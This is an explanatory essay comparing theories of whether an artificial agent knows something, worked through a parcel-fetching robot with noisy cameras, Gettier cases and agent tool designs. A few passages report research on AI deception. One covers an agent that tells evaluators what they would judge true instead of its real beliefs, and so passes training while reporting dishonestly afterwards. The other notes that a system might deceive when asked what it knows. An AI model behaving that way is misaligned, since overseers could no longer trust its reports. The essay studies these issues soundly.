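# What an artificial agent knows: information, probability, logic and justified true belief compared

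## What are we asking when we ask what an artificial agent knows?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in signals from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a warehouse robot or a language model that runs software tools. People often say that a robot knows where a parcel is, or that a language model knows the capital of France. Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge, have long asked what would make such statements true, and computer scientists have taken up the question more recently. The question also matters in practice. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) observe that a trained system may know things its developers do not, and study how the developers could get it to report them honestly. They concede in a footnote that philosophy has no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and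 they use the word in its everyday sense.

Several fields offer candidate theories. Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Theories of semantic information deal with what a signal is about. Probability theory sets rules for degrees of confidence, epistemic logic is the formal logic of "knows that", and a long philosophical tradition analyses knowledge as justified true belief. An agent may meet some of these standards, by carrying a great deal of information about its surroundings or holding perfectly coherent probabilities, and there may still be no agreed answer to whether it knows where the parcel is.

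### A robot, eight bays and two cameras

The agent is the system that senses and acts, and the environment is everything outside it. The state of either is its complete condition at a given moment. The running example is a robot that fetches parcels. A parcel is in one of eight bays, numbered 1 to 8, and each bay is equally likely. The robot's camera writes a bay number into a register, a small piece of memory that the steering program reads.

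There are two versions of the camera. The perfect camera always writes the right number. The 90% camera writes the right number nine times in ten and otherwise writes one of the other seven at random, so each wrong number has a 1 in 70 chance.

Suppose the register holds a 3. The pattern of charges in the memory cells is data, and in a different machine the same pattern might stand for a battery level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) distinguishes two uses of "information". In communications engineering, it measures how surprising a signal is, given how likely it was. In semantic theories, it is what the message conveys, here that the parcel is in bay 3. *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (Floridi 2005) argues that meaningful data count as information only if they are also true, which not everyone accepts. An agent believes something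 when it takes it to be so, even if it is wrong, but it can know that the parcel is in bay 3 only if the parcel is there. Most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief, since a guess can be right, but they disagree about what else it requires.

We can credit a parcel robot with beliefs in a thin sense that leaves open whether it has a mind. Belief in the ordinary sense seems to require one. But as Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and we can study such states without first deciding whether thermostats have minds.

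The theories compared here are nearly all about knowing that something is true, so this report sets aside knowing how to do something. Knowing that the parcel is in bay 3 seems different from knowing how to pick it up. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended this distinction in 1949 against the view that all know-how is knowledge of facts. *Knowledge How*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an instructor who points at a swimmer and correctly tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it but may still drown in the pool. Defenders of the view Ryle attacked reply that a swimmer grasps the same fact in a practical way that the pupil lacks. Critics say it is unclear what this practical way is. The robot's gripper control raises the same issue.

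### Propositions, worlds and probabilities

The clause after "knows that" expresses a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence says and is either true or false. "The parcel is in bay 3" and "Bay 3 has the parcel in it" express the same proposition. Chalmers describes two standard views of what propositions are. The first is that a proposition is a structure built out of concepts, much as a sentence is built out of words. The second is that a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way things could be.

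For the robot, a world need only specify which bay the parcel is in and which number the register holds. With the 90% camera, 64 worlds are possible. "The parcel is in bay 3" and "the register holds 3" are each true in eight of them, but only one world makes both true. With the perfect camera, only eight worlds are possible, and the two propositions are true in the same one. Anyone who identifies propositions with sets of worlds, and counts only the worlds the perfect camera permits, therefore cannot distinguish a fact about the parcel from a fact about the robot's memory.

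Probabilities attach to worlds. The chance that the parcel is in bay 3 and the 90% camera gets it right is 1/8 × 9/10, or 9/80. The chance that it is in some other particular bay while the register holds 3 is 1/8 × 1/70, or 1/560, and there are seven such bays, which together make 1/80. The conditional probability of one proposition given another is the share of the second one's probability that lies in worlds where the first is true too:

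$$P(\text{parcel in 3} \mid \text{register holds 3}) = \frac{9/80}{9/80 + 1/80} = 0.9$$

This probability equals the camera's success rate only because of how the example is set up. If bay 3 held the parcel only one day in a hundred, and the other bays shared the remaining days equally, the same camera and the same 3 in the register would give a probability of about 39% that the parcel was in bay 3, because false threes would outnumber true ones.

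A credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives a proposition. Under the usual rules, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, no credence is negative, the credences in all the worlds sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the worlds where it is true. When new evidence arrives, the agent sets its credence in every world incompatible with the evidence to zero and multiplies the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If a robot starts from the probabilities just given and finds a 3 in the register, it sets its credences in 56 worlds to zero and multiplies those in the remaining eight by eight, which gives bay 3 a credence of 0.9.

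These rules constrain how credences fit with one another and with the evidence, but they leave the starting point fairly free. Suppose a robot began with a credence of 0.9999 in bay 5, for no reason, and updated correctly on the 90% camera. With a 3 in its register, it would still be about 99.9% sure of bay 5. Some Bayesians object to that starting point, while others accept any starting point that is consistent.

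### Two places to look for knowledge

That robot, which is consistent but badly informed, illustrates the difference between logical and semantic accounts of what an agent knows. Logical accounts explain knowledge in terms of sentences, what follows from them, and credences that are consistent with one another, while semantic accounts explain it in terms of the relation between an internal state and what that state is about.

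Researchers in artificial intelligence drew this contrast in the 1980s. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, described the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact when its memory contains a formal sentence stating it, or sentences that logically imply it. Rosenschein's alternative was to analyze knowledge in terms of how the machine's state relates to the state of its environment over time. The parcel robot can be built to suit either view. One version stores a sentence, PARCEL-IN(3), along with rules for drawing conclusions from it. Another has only the register, wired to the steering. If a technician types PARCEL-IN(3) into the first robot while the parcel sits in bay 5, the stored-sentence view by itself gives no grounds for denying that the robot knows the parcel is in bay 3. The second robot contains no sentences, so on that view it knows nothing,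 even if its register has matched the parcel's bay every day for a year.

The labels overlap, though, and the overlap causes the most confusion in epistemic logic, whose central formula reads "agent *a* knows that *p*". Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, read this formula as a claim about the correlation between the machine's state and its environment's. They pointed out that other researchers often read it as a claim that the machine stores or can derive *p*. That reading comes easily because the formula is itself a sentence of logic. On Rosenschein and Kaelbling's reading, the formula still obeys the standard axioms, including the one that whatever an agent knows is true, but the machine need not store any formulas. The designer uses the logic to describe the machine from outside. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986),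 in *What Can Machines Know?*, use the same notion, on which a machine knows whatever its internal state guarantees, and they state explicitly that a machine may know something in this sense and still be unable to answer questions about it.

Probability is just as ambiguous. The figure 0.9 describes a physical fact about the camera, a relation between the register and the bay that holds whatever anyone thinks. It is also the credence the robot ought to have in what the camera reports, though its actual credence may differ.

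### Designed systems and trained ones

The parcel robot's designer chose the code, wired the camera to the register and wrote the manual, so we know what a 3 in the register means. The hard question about a designed system like this is whether a state with a known meaning amounts to knowledge. In a trained neural network, nobody assigned meanings to the numerical weights, of which there are often billions. A training procedure adjusted them until the network's outputs scored well. We therefore have to find out which of the network's states mean anything before we can ask whether they amount to knowledge.

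Chalmers connects this to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which is to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Chalmers warns that finding the concepts in a network is not enough to solve the problem. A researcher might establish that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active and still not know whether the network represents an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Even if the researcher identified the proposition, the network might be treating it as true, aiming at it, or merely supposing it.

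The problem is even starker when no agent is marked out in advance. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to a region of it, says that knowledge is accumulating there, and asks whether the listener can test this claim. The listener doesn't know how the knowledge is encoded, where the supposed agent begins and ends, or what mechanism does the computing. Flint wants an answer in terms of physics that does not take "agent" or "computer" as given, but rejects all four definitions the paper tries. The puzzle comes from a practical worry that a robot vacuum cleaner might, unknown to its owners, have built up a detailed understanding of the people in the home.

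In the discussion below the post, Chris Leong objected that a collection of particles represents something only within some frame of interpretation, so the question has no answer independent of a frame. Flint replied by asking whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it. The exchange did not settle the matter. Leong's objection gives us reason to doubt that physics alone can show what something represents, but a frame that many different readers could discover independently is hardly arbitrary.

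Flint argues that simply asking a system what it knows may not work, because it might deceive us. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a more general limit. An agent that reports its own beliefs and an agent that gives whatever answers its human evaluators would judge true can behave identically throughout training, even if every evaluation is correct. They may differ only afterwards, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong. So no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the system, but those methods require some idea of what to look for.

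### Six tests for an account of knowledge

A full account of knowledge should handle six things, and the parcel robot supplies a case for each.

*Content* comes first because the other five presuppose it. When the perfect camera puts a 3 in the register, the robot might know that the parcel is in bay 3, that the register holds 3, or that a box-shaped patch of brown lies in a certain part of the image. These three propositions may always be true together. An account passes the test if it settles which proposition the robot knows, not merely that the robot's state correlates with something.

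To pass the *truth* test, an account must not count a false belief as knowledge. If the 90% camera writes 3 while the parcel is in bay 5, the robot does not know that the parcel is in bay 3, however confident it is and however good its record. Shannon's mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Because it averages over good and bad readings, it cannot exclude this case by itself.

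A simple way to exclude falsehoods from knowledge is to require a guarantee against *error*. In epistemic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains it, an agent knows something if and only if its information rules out every possibility of error. No register value does that with the 90% camera, so by this standard the robot never knows which bay the parcel is in, even on the nine days in ten when the number is right. Real sensors are all more like the 90% camera than the perfect one. An account of knowledge should allow an agent to know things through a noisy sensor. It should also count a wrong reading as a mistake about the parcel, which it cannot do if a state is only about things it never gets wrong.

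If the camera jams, the register might hold 3 every day, wherever the parcel is. One day in eight, the parcel is in bay 3 and the robot's state is true. If the camera had worked faultlessly for years, the robot may even have good grounds for trusting it, but it seems wrong to call this knowledge. This is the *luck* test, and philosophers call such examples Gettier cases. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar fault in their paper, a wind gauge stuck at "no wind". Once their capable agent learns of the fault, it stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

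A robot with a perfect camera, a floor plan and a list of blocked aisles still needs *computation* to find the shortest route to the parcel. The route follows from what the robot has stored, but the robot has not worked it out until its route-planning program has run. If an account holds that agents know everything that follows from what they know, then the robot already knows the route before the program runs, and the account cannot capture what changes when the program finishes.

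The sixth test, *use*, separates information an agent can act on from information that is only stored. Suppose the camera also saves every image to a disk that none of the robot's programs can read. An engineer with the disk could recover every customer's address from the parcel labels in the images, but nothing the robot can do depends on them. Flint makes the same distinction for the vacuum cleaner, arguing that video recordings of the household would be less worrying than a working model of how its members think, even if the recordings contained all the data needed to build one. Flint is concerned about the machine's capacity to act on such a model, whether or not it ever does.

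## Can a machine have justified true beliefs, and would that be knowledge?

Justification is the best-known proposal for what knowledge requires beyond true belief. An agent S knows a proposition P, on this analysis, if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. Philosophers call this the justified true belief analysis, or the traditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) treats the name "traditional" as a convenient fiction, because the analysis was spelled out mainly by its twentieth-century critics.

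Truth here depends only on how things are, whether or not anyone can check. Belief means outright belief, which is closer to regarding a question as settled than to thinking an answer likely. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, as when a man feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does. It does not require S to have argued for P, since most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to justify believing it.

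People also use "know" more loosely, to mean just having a true belief, though the dispute is about the stricter sense. A teacher who wonders how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just count the right answers. Much everyday talk about what language models know is probably like this. In this sense, a robot with a true belief about the parcel's location knows where it is, however it came by that belief.

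### Gettier's argument and the jammed camera

Gettier (1963) argued in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, that justification, truth and belief are not enough for knowledge. His two premises are that a person can be justified in believing something false and that deduction preserves justification. The second premise means that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q for that reason, then S is justified in believing Q.

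Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is therefore a justified true belief, although he based it on a count of Jones's coins and it is true because of his own.

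Such cases are much older than Gettier. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and then finds water under a rock at that spot. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right.

The parcel robot with a jammed camera can be right by the same kind of luck as the person looking at the clock. Suppose the perfect camera had passed every test but jammed this morning, so that it now always reports bay 3, and today the parcel happens to be in bay 3. If we grant that the robot has beliefs and that the camera's record justifies them, the robot has a justified true belief that the parcel is in bay 3, but it would have driven to the wrong place if the parcel had been in any other bay.

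### Repairs to the definition

Michael Clark proposed in 1963 that a belief is knowledge only if all the grounds it rests on are true. Smith's belief fails this condition because he relied on the falsehood that Jones would get the job. The robot's belief also fails if its software stores the sentence "the camera is working" and uses it to derive PARCEL-IN(3), since the robot has then reasoned from a falsehood. But if the register drives the steering directly, the robot has inferred nothing and so has used no false premise. Clark's condition therefore treats two robots with the same broken camera differently, which is odd.

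In the usual counterexample to Clark's condition that knowledge must not rest on a false premise, James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that a dog is there. He is looking at a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight, but a real dog is hidden nearby. His belief is true and justified, and it seems to come directly from vision rather than from a false premise. Clark's condition can also be too strict. Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, repeats an example of Keith Lehrer's in which Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks both Jones and Brown do. Only Jones does, so one of Smith's grounds is false, but he still knows that someone in the office owns a Ford.

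Goldman proposed instead that S knows P if and only if the fact that P is causally connected "in an 'appropriate' way" with S's believing it. Perception and memory are appropriate connections, and so are chains of well-supported inference in which S correctly works out how the fact led to the evidence. A common cause can also connect the fact and the belief, so the fact need not cause the belief. For example, a friend's intention to go downtown on Monday can cause both the trip and my belief on Sunday that it will happen.

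One of Goldman's examples closely resembles the jammed camera. A hologram of a vase blocks someone's view of a real vase. The viewer believes, correctly, that there is a vase in front of him, but he does not see that there is, because the real vase played no part in producing the belief. The parcel likewise played no part in producing the 3, so the robot does not know where the parcel is. But Goldman's account depends heavily on the word "appropriate". Suppose the forklift that put the parcel in bay 3 also bumped the camera and jammed it at 3. The delivery is then a common cause of the parcel's position and the robot's belief. Goldman could still deny that the robot knows, since perception does not normally work like that, but he would need to say which causal routes count.

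Carl Ginet devised the best-known counterexample to the causal theory. Henry is driving through a county full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. The barn causes his belief through ordinary eyesight, yet he seems to be right by luck. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) dropped the requirement that the fact be causally connected with the belief, though he still explained knowledge by the processes that produce beliefs.

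Reliabilists about knowledge replace justification with the requirement that the belief come from a reliable process, one that tends to yield true beliefs. Suppose cameras of this make jam on one morning in 10,000 and are otherwise always right. Such a camera is right on more than 99.99% of all mornings, but on only one in eight of the mornings when it has jammed. So we cannot say whether the robot's belief came from a reliable process until we specify which process we mean. Philosophers call this the generality problem. "Reading a jammed camera" seems the natural description, but perhaps only because we have already decided that the robot doesn't know. The barn case is also a problem for reliabilists, because Henry's eyesight is reliable by any ordinary measure.

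Robert Nozick's 1981 condition for knowledge, called sensitivity, is that S would not believe P if P were false. On the usual reading, this means that S does not believe P in the nearest possible worlds where P is false. If the parcel had been in bay 5, a working camera would have written 5, but the jammed camera would still have written 3, so the robot does not know that the parcel is in bay 3.

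The sensitivity condition gives the cleanest treatment of the jam, but it has an awkward consequence for robots whose cameras work. Suppose such a robot also believes that the parcel is not in some other bay with the camera jammed at 3. The robot would hold this belief even if it were false, so the belief is not sensitive. Under the condition, then, the robot knows that the parcel is in bay 3 but does not know that it is not in another bay with a jammed camera reporting 3, even though the second follows from the first. Keith DeRose called such combinations abominable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man knows that he has hands but does not know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity for reasons like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes that Nozick conceded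 another limit: the condition cannot cover necessary truths, since there are no possible worlds in which they are false.

Ernest Sosa suggested safety as a replacement in 1999. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby worlds where the agent holds it. If someone could easily have put the parcel in another bay this morning, the belief of the robot with the jammed camera is unsafe. A robot with a working camera can safely believe that it is not being misled, as long as jams occur only in sufficiently remote worlds. But suppose a long-standing contract reserves bay 3 for this parcel, so nobody could easily have put it anywhere else. The first robot's belief is now safe, but its camera is still jammed, and it seems no closer to knowing where the parcel is.

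Juan Comesaña gives a counterexample in which a belief seems to be knowledge but is not safe. Judy gives every guest correct directions to a Halloween party, but if she sees Michael, the host will move the party elsewhere. One guest nearly came in a very realistic Michael costume, in which case the party would have moved and Judy's directions would have misled him. He wore a different costume, and he seems to know where the party is. Defenders of safety can reply that the world in which he dresses as Michael does not count as nearby, but they then have to explain what does.

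In later work, Sosa compared a believer to an archer. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, which is belief that is true because of the believer's skill. The robot had a good camera until this morning and its belief is true, but the camera's quality does not explain why the belief is true. Henry is a harder case, because his good eyesight does seem to explain why he is right. Sosa accepts that Henry knows there is a barn, but says he lacks a further, "reflective" kind of knowledge.

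Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue. These acts require a motive, such as wanting the truth, as well as skill. In *What is Knowledge?*, she also describes the knower as a conscious subject. A camera and its software might have skill in Sosa's sense, but it is hard to see how they could have the motive.

### Why the counterexamples keep coming

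*The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) gives a recipe for constructing such problems. It starts with a belief that is justified strongly enough for knowledge and meets any extra condition in the definition of knowledge, but is false through bad luck. It then adds an unrelated piece of good luck that makes the belief true without changing the justification. For example, Mary has good eyesight and sees a man in her husband's usual chair, so she believes that her husband is in the living room. The man is actually her husband's brother, who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her belief is still true, because her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she cannot see him.

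Noisy sensors produce Gettier cases in ordinary operation. Suppose a third camera gets a clear image nine times in ten and otherwise writes a number from 1 to 8 at random. It is right 91.25% of the time, including 1.25% by luck. If the camera's overall record justifies the robot's beliefs, one in 73 of its correct readings gives the robot a Gettier case, and nothing in the register distinguishes that reading from the other 72.

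The recipe assumes that the justification, or whatever takes its place, is closely tied to truth but does not guarantee it. If it did, there would be no justified false belief to start from. The recipe works against the repairs that require a reliable process or no false premises, because a false belief can meet either requirement. It does not work against the causal condition, sensitivity or apt belief, because no false belief can meet them. Nor can a false belief meet the safety condition, if the actual world counts as a nearby one. Those conditions need counterexamples designed for them, like the barns and the Halloween party.

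Zagzebski considered several responses to the Gettier problem. Philosophers could require justification to guarantee truth, but few have wanted to, and a robot with a real, fallible sensor would then hardly ever be justified. They could weaken the link between justification and truth until most justified beliefs were false, and accept that knowledge can depend on luck. Or they could add a condition to the definition of knowledge that excludes luck, but they would have to specify which kind, because someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle is lucky to learn what is in it but still knows it.

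In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson concluded, more radically, that philosophers should not try to define knowledge as belief plus other conditions. He takes knowledge to be the most general factive mental state, where "factive" means that nobody can be in the state unless the proposition is true. On his view, an agent's evidence is exactly what it knows. On a normal morning, the robot's evidence might include the fact that the parcel is in bay 3, but on the morning of the jam it includes at most the fact that the register holds 3.

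Williamson agrees that knowledge must be safe, but thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can tell whether their belief was safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no very straightforward argument for this view, and the case for it rests mostly on how well it works as a theory. The view may be right about people, but it doesn't much help an engineer find out whether a robot knows something, because it gives no independent list of conditions to check.

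### What a machine's beliefs could be

The traditional analysis of knowledge and its repairs all require belief. Friedl and colleagues distinguish representationalist theories, which explain belief by internal representations, from dispositionalist theories, which explain it by how a system behaves. The parcel robot fits both kinds of theory reasonably well, because its register stands for a bay and it drives to that bay.

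*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies theories of this kind to language agents, programs that are built around a language model and represent their beliefs and goals in ordinary sentences. It concludes that such systems can have beliefs on a wide range of theories. Language agents can qualify, for example, if a belief is whatever disposes a system to act and reason in certain ways. Psychofunctionalists instead define belief by the role it plays in an empirical theory of human cognition, so for them the answer depends on how much a machine's workings resemble ours.

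Some authors set stricter conditions for knowledge. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model has no internal means of testing, withdrawing or defending a claim. They say it distinguishes likely continuations of a text from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones, so it is not an epistemic agent even when it is accurate. Krzanowski (2026) also opposes crediting language models with justified true belief, and contrasts statistical correlations between words with human epistemic agency. But a model trained to predict text might still learn to distinguish truth from falsehood, because true statements are often more likely than false ones. To find out whether it has, researchers have to look inside the network. The argument also does not cover the software that runs an agent, which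 can check a claim against a database and delete the claim.

*Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that truth, justification, belief and the absence of Gettier-style luck do not require conscious experience. Anyone who considers these conditions sufficient for knowledge must therefore accept that an AI system without experience could know things, and anyone who objects must add a condition, such as Zagzebski's requirement of a conscious subject. The argument assumes that a system without experience can have beliefs, which an opponent would probably dispute. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, in terms of the causal structure behind a system's performance.

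*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a language model's confidence in its answers as its degree of belief and examines how that confidence responds to evidence. Given true evidence, the models were confident and accurate. They responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate, although it should have made no difference. This is some evidence against treating the models as believers whose confidence consistently follows the evidence. It does not show whether they have outright beliefs, which the traditional analysis of knowledge requires.

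Knowledge may not require confidence. In Colin Radford's 1966 example, Albert thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right, because he once learned them and never quite forgot. Radford argued that Albert knows when Queen Elizabeth died without believing it. Critics reply either that Albert tacitly believes it or that he is too unsure to know it. The same dispute could arise over a language model that gives correct answers with low confidence.

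*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the question by judging what a system asserts, without attributing mental states to it. A chatbot with no access to tracking data makes an unjustified assertion when it tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday." Judging assertions is a sensible way to decide whether to rely on the chatbot, but it does not settle whether the chatbot knows anything.

### Reasons and reliable processes

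Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is inside the believer, and often only on what the believer can become aware of. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for example, hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the believer's evidence, which they take to consist of mental states. Externalists hold that other facts can matter too, such as whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. A robot with only a register and steering could have justified beliefs on an externalist view, but it has no reasons that it could review. If we add a log of the camera's test results and a program that checks the log before relying on the camera, the robot has something like available reasons, provided they need to be available only to its programs and not to a conscious mind.

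An agent can have good reasons for a belief without holding the belief because of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. The robot is in the same position if its log is stored on a disk that the steering program never reads. So is a language model that answers correctly and, when asked why, gives a good argument that played no part in producing the answer.

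On the morning of the jam, the log shows no errors, so an internalist would say that the robot's belief is as well justified as ever. An externalist who counts only the camera's performance since it jammed would say that the belief is not justified, and is therefore neither a justified true belief nor a Gettier case.

Goldman dropped the requirement that a knower be able to state a justification. In his example, he knows that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 even though he has forgotten the encyclopedia where he read it, because memory preserves the causal link. That seems right, since people have forgotten where they learned most of what they know. A language model that gives 1809 has a similar causal link, which runs from the birth through records and encyclopedias to the text that shaped its weights. But Goldman had believed the encyclopedia was trustworthy and had inferred the birth year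 from it with good reason, whereas basic training on text pushes a model towards whatever claims the text contains. Someone who thinks the model knows Lincoln's birth year needs a substitute for that inference, perhaps the agreement of many independent sources in the training data.

### When software treats a guess as an observation

In a common design for language-model agents, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a database search, and bases its next step on the result, which it receives as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this design confuses how a claim arrived with what justifies it. For example, the parcel robot's planning software might call a tool named "parcel locator". The tool could read the camera, or it could query a second language model, whose answer, "bay 3", is a guess based on past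 orders. The planner would receive the same words labelled as an observation in both cases, although only the camera reading is one.

The paper defines the warrant of a proposition P as a pair, the observations O that support it and the inference rules I that lead from them to P:

$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

Semantic laundering happens when a system treats a weakly warranted proposition as strongly warranted after it passes through an interface, although no step has strengthened its warrant. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds new observations or new rules that someone has independently validated. In the paper's medical example, a model suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The software records this suggestion as an observation, then allows the system to assert the diagnosis without qualification.

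The main theorem assumes that the software treats the agent's statements and its tools' outputs as interchangeable, that it accepts every tool result as an observation, and that model-generated statements can influence whether it asserts a claim, qualifies it or refuses to make it. Suppose the agent sends a statement *p₁* to a tool that contains a second model, and the tool returns *p₂*. The software accepts *p₂* as an observation and uses it to decide the status of *p₁*, so one generated statement helps justify another. Romanchuk and Bondar call this circular and conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such software. They argue that a better model would not help, because even an ideal one produces statements, not observations. They want software to label its tools as observers (such as sensors and database queries), computations (such as sorting) or generators (such as language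 models), and never to count a generator's output as an observation.

The argument identifies a real defect, but "inevitable" is too strong. The proof shows that the software allows one model's output to support another's without distinguishing that output from a sensor reading. Whether that support is circular depends on the models. Two copies of the same model will share many errors, but a second model with different training could be worth consulting. A reliabilist would also say that a model that was always right was an excellent source of justified beliefs. Romanchuk and Bondar rule this out by stipulating that only observations and admissible rules confer warrant. Their result is a deduction from assumptions, and they report no experiments.

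They also describe laundering as the Gettier problem built into software, and argue that labelling tools removes the conditions under which Gettier cases arise. The jammed camera is a counterexample. Because the camera is a sensor, its 3 would be correctly labelled as an observation, and the robot would still be right only by luck. Laundering is better understood as a failure of justification that labels could prevent, in which the software records a claim as well supported when it isn't.

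### Flint's complaint

Flint, who posed the puzzle about the sealed shipping container, found the philosophical literature on knowledge disappointing because it is mostly about what people mean by words such as "know" and "believe". Flint also objected that it assumes there are subjects with beliefs, instead of starting from a physical world and asking what in it amounts to knowledge. As a result, Flint argued, the literature does not help anyone find out whether a trained system understands more than its developers expected.

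The complaint about words is only partly fair. Goldman said in 1967 that he aimed to give the conditions under which "S knows p" is true, not its meaning, and he concluded that whether someone knows something is partly a causal question. Hilary Kornblith has argued that knowledge is a natural kind, to be investigated as scientists investigate other natural kinds. Fred Dretske explained knowledge as belief caused by information.

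Flint's point about subjects is stronger, because these definitions start with an agent S that believes P, and identifying the agent and its beliefs in a trained network may take most of the effort. Goldman also warned that the conditions under which someone knows something are not a procedure for finding out whether they do, and Flint wanted a procedure.

But a physical account would also face the problem of luck. On the morning of the jam, the parcel is in bay 3 and the register holds 3, which could also be true on a good morning. The two mornings differ in how the 3 got there, and in what the register would have held if the parcel had been somewhere else. A physical account therefore needs some condition about causes or alternatives, like Goldman's or Nozick's, even if it never mentions belief. An engineer can check such a condition directly for the parcel robot by moving the parcel to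 bay 5 and seeing whether the register changes.

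## Is a high enough probability knowledge?

The traditional analysis treats belief as all or nothing, but a robot with the 90% camera has reason to be fairly sure of a reading but not certain. Perhaps an agent knows something if it is true and the agent's credence in it is high enough. This account would allow for knowledge from noisy sensors and replace the disputed idea of justification with a number. To test it, we first need to see how probability is related to logic.

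### How logic limits probabilities

*Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) extends ordinary logic to sentences that are more or less probable. The method sorts possible worlds by which of the sentences are true in them and gives each kind of world a probability. As with credences, a sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the kinds of world where it is true. Logic excludes some kinds of world, such as those where "p" and "if p then q" are true but "q" is false.

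Let p be "the parcel came on the morning van" and q be "the parcel is in bay 3". Suppose that p has probability 0.9 and so does "if p then q". Nilsson reads the conditional as "not p, or q", which is false only where p is true and q is false. Worlds of that kind therefore have probability 0.1. Since p has probability 0.9 overall, the worlds where p and q are both true have probability 0.8. The other 0.1 belongs to worlds where p is false, and the premises leave open whether q is true in all, some or none of them. So q has a probability of at least 0.8 and at most 0.9. In general:

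$$P(p) + P(\text{if } p \text{ then } q) - 1 \;\le\; P(q) \;\le\; P(\text{if } p \text{ then } q)$$

An expert who also gave q a probability of 0.5 would be inconsistent, much like someone who asserted p and "if p then q" but denied q. If a program needs a single number, one option Nilsson considers is to choose the probabilities that assume the least beyond the premises. This splits the undecided 0.1 equally and gives q a probability of 0.85.

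Such ranges are normal, because the probabilities of two sentences do not usually fix the probability that both are true. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) gives a short proof that also works for the robot. "The parcel is in bays 1 to 4" and "the parcel is in bays 5 to 8" each have probability 1/2, and the probability that both are true is 0. But if we combine the first sentence with itself, each still has probability 1/2, and the probability that both are true is also 1/2.

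In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (1988), Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo turned Nilsson's approach into a formal language with a complete set of axioms. Its formulas compare weighted sums of probabilities, so a designer can state that bay 3 is at least twice as likely as bay 5 without specifying either probability. They proved that deciding whether any assignment of probabilities satisfies a given formula is NP-complete, as is the same problem for ordinary "and", "or" and "not". They also extended the language to conditional probabilities, where the problem is at least as hard and may be harder (*Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability*, 2025).

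### What a camera reading is worth

The robot needs conditional probabilities because a high probability for "if p then q" does not mean that q is likely once p turns out to be true. Before the robot looks, "if the register holds 5, the parcel is in bay 3" has a probability of about 0.88, because the register probably won't hold 5. If it does hold 5, the probability that the parcel is in bay 3 is only 1 in 70. To learn from a reading, the robot should use the conditional probability given that reading. As we saw, this raises its credence in bay 3 from 1/8 to 0.9 when the 90% camera writes 3.

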